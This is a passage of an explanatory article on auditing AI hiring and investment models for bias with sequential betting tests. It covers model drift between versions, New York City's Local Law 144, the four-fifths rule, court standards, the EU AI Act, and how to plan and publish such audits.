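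| Characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of nine effects detected a change in their pattern over the year (p = 0.005). The evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker. The study used only 36 founder names, and when Facchini treated them as a sample from a larger set, no individual change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The five-week comparison makes random variation a less likely explanation for the largest changes. For example, the effect of a French name changed about four times as much over the year as in the following five weeks.

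Facchini can't determine what caused the change. OpenAI may have altered how it served the model, or replaced the model while keeping the same identifier. The 2025 run didn't record which model produced each response, so the comparison relies on the identifier in the saved code.

Some results changed within five weeks. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the effect of an elite university rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and the effect of a female founder rose from 0.41 to 0.50, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Both changes remained significant after correction. However, most of the second run ran much faster than the rest, so a temporary difference in how Anthropic served the model could have caused the changes.

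Replacement models differed from their predecessors in all four comparisons. DeepSeek's old model invested in founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than in other founders, and with its successor this gap grew to 33 points. Among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. For three of the four providers, including DeepSeek, the two audits were a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from that of anything else that changed.

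The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. An elite university raised the amount in all 16 runs, and so did being a female founder. An auditor who knows this has good reason to check a new model for the same bias, but she can't assume that the old figures still apply. (Education isn't a protected attribute, and Facchini doesn't claim that the preference for elite universities is unfair.)

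### How long an audit result lasts

If an auditor rejects the hypothesis that a lender was fair at every step, that finding about the past remains valid even if the lender later changes its model. A later change is a bigger problem for a clearance, because people usually want it as assurance about future decisions. A clearance applies to the model and population that the auditor tested, and extending it to next month means assuming that neither will change enough to matter.

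Facchini's results don't support any standard expiry date for audits. GPT-4.1 changed little in five weeks and more in a year, while Claude changed noticeably in five weeks. New York City nevertheless accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for changes range from zero to six months, and that providers missed them in both cases that could be checked. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and running a new audit whenever the version changes.

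A sequential auditor can use the model's version record to tell when to start a new test. She keeps any rejection as a finding about the old version. For the new version, she resets the gambler's wealth to one dollar, though she can keep the old choice of λ. She also runs a change detector in case the record is incomplete or the applicants change.

Frequent updates can make it impossible for an auditor to clear any single version of a model. Even if a lender has no gap, ruling out a gap of 5 points takes about 1,200 pairs with the $20 threshold, so a lender that retrains its model every 1,000 pairs replaces each version before the auditor can clear it. She can clear only the average over several versions, in which a version that favours men can cancel out one that favours women.

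## Would an early stop stand up in a legal or regulatory audit?

An early stop can serve as evidence in an official audit but can't replace one. An employer in New York City that screens job applicants with software needs a new bias audit every year, and its auditor may run a betting test on every decision in between. If the test stops in March because the gambler has reached $20, the employer still has to publish the figures the city requires, and the audit law doesn't make it stop using the tool. Neither that law, American federal law nor the European Union's AI Act prescribes anytime-valid tests.

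### New York City's yearly audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a bias audit is an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that includes testing a tool for disparate impact. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains how to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of that group the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

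If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This is awkward in a sequential audit because the median isn't known until the last applicant has arrived. An auditor with a complete file can calculate the median first and then shuffle the records. With live applicants, she has to fix a cut-off beforehand, so her criterion differs slightly from the city's.

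Comparing scores with the median can also miss a difference between groups. The earlier model scores men at 0.4 or 0.6 and women at 0.2 or 0.8, but its impact ratio is 1.00 because half of each sex scores above the median. The firm Holistic AI warned the city about score distributions with two peaks in a public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

New York's bias audit law doesn't set a ratio that counts as a fail. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, the law requires no particular action whatever the results, though discrimination law still applies. New York's law requires only that employers publish the figures, although Pitsiorlas and colleagues write that local bias audit laws require statistical evidence of compliance. The rule does let an employer use test data when it has too few real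 decisions for a "statistically significant bias audit", but DCWP has set no specific requirement for significance and leaves the judgment to the auditor. DCWP also forbids inferring race or sex, so an auditor can't fill gaps in the records with estimates from surnames and addresses.

Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a New York State Comptroller review of July 2023 to June 2025 that called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City*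 (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The division could run sequential tests, but the city has announced no plan to do so.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant.

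When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow the agencies to consider results over a longer period. This is reasonable, but checking the results again as data accumulate raises the false alarm rate, and the Guidelines contain no correction for this.

Courts rely more on statistical significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court wrote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make random selection a suspect explanation. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05 and three to about 0.003, if the expert tested the data only once. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed a drug test. A federal appeals court held that the difference was enough for an initial showing of disparate impact because it was statistically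 significant, and declined to require a violation of the four-fifths rule as well.

An early stop can help show that there is a significant gap, but a gap alone doesn't win a case under Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, and the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused. An early stop can't help settle either of those issues.

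### When the ratio and the evidence disagree

In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men, the most selected group, and 7 of 17 Native American women. The women's impact ratio is 0.79. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90. A tool that gave everyone in both groups a 52.2% chance of selection would produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in four.

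There are about 24 white men for each of these women, so the gambler bets on the difference between the white men's average and each woman's decision. If that average is 52.2% every time, each of the ten women turned down multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.522λ, and each of the seven selected multiplies it by 1 − 0.478λ. Even with the best constant λ, chosen in hindsight, she ends with

1.231<sup>10</sup> × 0.789<sup>7</sup> = $1.51.

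(The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but the employer must still publish the group's numbers.)

The opposite happens with larger groups. In the same example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.009. A gambler who pairs each Black applicant with a white one and bets with the best λ would have about $13 after 390 pairs. If the tool keeps selecting people at these rates, the ratio stays at 0.84, but she passes $20 after about 456 pairs, or about 890 if she spreads her dollar over all λ.

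DCWP's second example is a tool that scores 168 people for "culture fit". Ten of the 14 combinations of sex and race have a ratio below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.33. A standard test of whether the 14 scoring rates differ by more than chance gives a p-value of about 0.5. The ratios are low partly because each group's rate is divided by the highest of many noisy rates. One of the two groups tied for the highest rate has only four people.

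An auditor who cares about the four-fifths rule can build it into the bet. For each pair, she multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(0.8 × man's decision − woman's decision),

with λ between 0 and 1. If the tool selects women at least 0.8 times as often as men, the bracket averages zero or less, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.7. With the best λ, she needs about 940 pairs to show that the true ratio is below 0.8, but only about 131 to show that the rates differ. An audit report therefore has to state which of the two claims the auditor tested.

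### Federal retreat, state rules and the AI Act

The Guidelines may not last. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its interpretations of disparate impact under Title VII, including the Guidelines, are unconstitutional. The department argued that these interpretations pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then issued an interim rule removing the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations.

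The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the EEOC has also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face liability because the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law. Private plaintiffs can bring the cases the EEOC drops. In lending, the CFPB's 2026 rule goes further and rejects disparate-impact liability in the regulation itself.

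New York City's law doesn't depend on the Guidelines, but it uses the racial categories from a federal workforce report. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the administration wants to abolish that report. If the report is abolished, the city might have to define the categories itself.

Under California's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias, and how recently and thoroughly, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The rules don't prescribe a particular test. An employer that monitors continuously could fairly claim that its evidence is recent, but its records could also help a plaintiff prove that it knew about a gap. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes compliance there as increasingly complex.

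The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring continuous checks. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Dai and colleagues note that Articles 85 and 87 also let individuals submit reports. The Act sets no fairness criterion, threshold or significance test for providers' monitoring.

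The Act's 2024 text applied these duties to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a provider should check which timetable is in force.

| Source of the duty | What someone has to calculate or show | Significance test | Repeated or continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 and its rule | Selection or scoring rates, impact ratios | No set requirement | Once a year |
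| Uniform Guidelines | Selection rates against four-fifths of the highest | Relevant, especially with small numbers or small gaps | At least yearly, with longer periods if numbers are small |
| Title VII in court | A disparity caused by a particular practice | Usual, but with no fixed cut-off | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act | Continued compliance, from performance data | None | Throughout the system's lifetime |

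None of these texts covers how to control false alarms when an auditor tests repeatedly. This omission matters most under the AI Act, which calls for providers to keep checking a system for as long as it is in use.

### Audits as hypothesis tests, and precedents elsewhere

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, 2024) treats an AI audit as a hypothesis test and compares it with legal procedure. The auditor presumes that the system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, and a failure to reject that presumption is more like an acquittal than proof of innocence. Dai and colleagues note that the paper mainly covers audits done after the fact. In a continuing audit, repeating an ordinary test would increase the chance of wrongly finding that a compliant system breaks the rules.

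As of December 2026, no regulator, court or company is known to have relied on an anytime-valid test to decide whether an AI system was fair. The published fairness applications are research experiments. Sequential tests have official uses in two other fields.

Since 2017, Colorado has used election audits that can stop early, like those described above. They are called risk-limiting because officials set a limit on the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. Officials roll dice in public to choose the starting number for the random draw, so nobody can control which ballots are sampled. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they can count every ballot by hand. A fairness auditor with a complete file of decisions can also check every one as a last resort, but an auditor who watches live decisions can't.

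Vaccine monitoring is closer to a fairness audit because the data arrive over time and the number of future cases is unknown. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with several health-care organisations, has checked new vaccines about once a week. It has used a maximised sequential probability ratio test, which divides the highest likelihood of the data under any raised risk by their likelihood under the usual risk. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use the same kind of statistic, but the vaccine test's threshold is calculated for a set maximum number of cases to keep the overall false alarm rate at α.

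These checks flagged seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and in 2008 federal advisers stopped preferring it to separate injections. An alarm starts an investigation, and researchers then do further studies to determine whether the risk is real. A fairness regulator could likewise treat an early stop as grounds for demanding internal records.

### What to fix before the first decision

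If the audit is of a hiring tool, the employer's lawyer will ask whether the auditor chose her method after seeing the results. The auditor can answer with a dated plan that she lodged with the regulator or another third party before the first decision.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Selection rates among everyone who applies for the role |
| Groups | Women and men, using self-reported sex |
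| False alarm rate | α = 0.05, so the auditor rejects at $20 |
| Tolerance | Women's rate at least 0.8 times men's |
| Betting rule | The deposited code, with λ between 0 and 1 and updated only from earlier pairs |
| Order | By time of application, pairing people from the same week |
| Exclusions | Applications withdrawn before the tool's decision |

The order of the records needs as much care as α. Suppose the tool treats both sexes alike across a whole file, but an opponent of the employer arranges the file so that the tool selected only the man in each of the first twelve pairs. A gambler who bets 0.29 on the difference between the decisions then has $21 after the twelfth pair. The employer could delay a rejection by arranging the file the other way. If the records already exist, the auditor should shuffle them herself, using a random number drawn in public.

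The auditor doesn't have to fix the sample size or the stopping time in advance. She may stop because the budget has run out or because a newspaper has published a complaint, and she may extend the audit after planning to end it, as long as she doesn't act on advance knowledge of decisions she hasn't yet bet on.

If the auditor realises halfway that another criterion matters more, she has to write a new plan, start again with $1 on new applicants, and report both audits.

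### What to publish at the stop

The auditor should publish the plan and any departures from it, together with:

- the dates covered and the version of the model, since, as Facchini argues, the evidence can expire when the provider changes it
- the number of people in each group, the number selected, and the number left out because their group was unknown
- the gambler's wealth after every pair, with the code and, where privacy allows, the data needed to recalculate it
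- the observed gap and impact ratio, alongside a confidence sequence, because an early stop tends to exaggerate the gap
- the exact hypothesis she rejected, or a statement that she rejected none.

A regulator should also keep a public list of every audit it begins. If it audits 100 fair employers at α = 0.05, it will falsely accuse at most five of them on average, but a reader who sees only the accusations can't account for these errors without knowing how many audits were run.

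In New York City the employer still needs the yearly figures. DCWP doesn't specify which period the historical data must cover, but an audit that limits the data to a particular period should include the reason. The safest course is to calculate the yearly ratios from all available decisions, not only those before the stop, and publish the sequential result next to them.

### Whether to stop early

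The best argument for stopping early is that people are being turned down while the audit runs. Suppose a tool judges 5,000 women a year and selects 45% of them, compared with 60% of men. It turns down 750 more women a year than it would at the men's rate. A gambler who spreads her dollar over all λ reaches the $20 needed for a rejection after about 233 pairs, when the tool has turned down about 35 more women than it would have at the men's rate. Stopping then prevents further harm only if somebody acts on the finding, which Local Law 144 doesn't require, so an employer or regulator should decide in advance what a rejection will lead to.

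Early stopping also saves money when each case needs an expert. If an expert charges $50 to judge whether an applicant was qualified, an audit that stops after 233 pairs costs $23,300, while a planned audit of 1,000 pairs costs $100,000. A planned audit of exactly the right size would cost $17,300, but the auditor would have to know the gap beforehand.

The first objection is that a short audit gives little information about the size of the gap, which a court may need to know to judge whether the difference matters in practice. The auditor can answer this objection by collecting more data after the test rejects the null hypothesis. If the employer withdraws the tool at once, she can still run it on stored applications without letting its decisions affect anyone.

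Courts' unfamiliarity with these tests is a harder objection to answer. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), American federal judges have asked, among other things, whether an expert's method has a known error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. An anytime-valid test does well on error rates because its guarantee holds even when the auditor stops early, a decision that an opposing expert would otherwise attack. On acceptance, its supporters can cite the statistical literature and the use of sequential tests in elections and medicine, but no court ruling in a fairness case. An auditor who expects a lawsuit would be wise to plan a conventional analysis of a fixed period as well, and to state beforehand how she will handle a disagreement between the two.

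The early applicants may also differ from the rest. If graduates apply in September and experienced workers in spring, an audit that stops in October describes only how the tool treats graduates. When the decisions are already on file, the auditor can avoid this problem by testing them in random order. For live decisions, she can set a minimum period, such as a full hiring season, before making a claim about the whole year. Waiting doesn't weaken a rejection already reached, but it leaves the tool in use. A regulator could instead ask the employer to review the tool by hand as soon as the gambler's wealth passes $20, and wait until the season ends to make a finding about the whole year.
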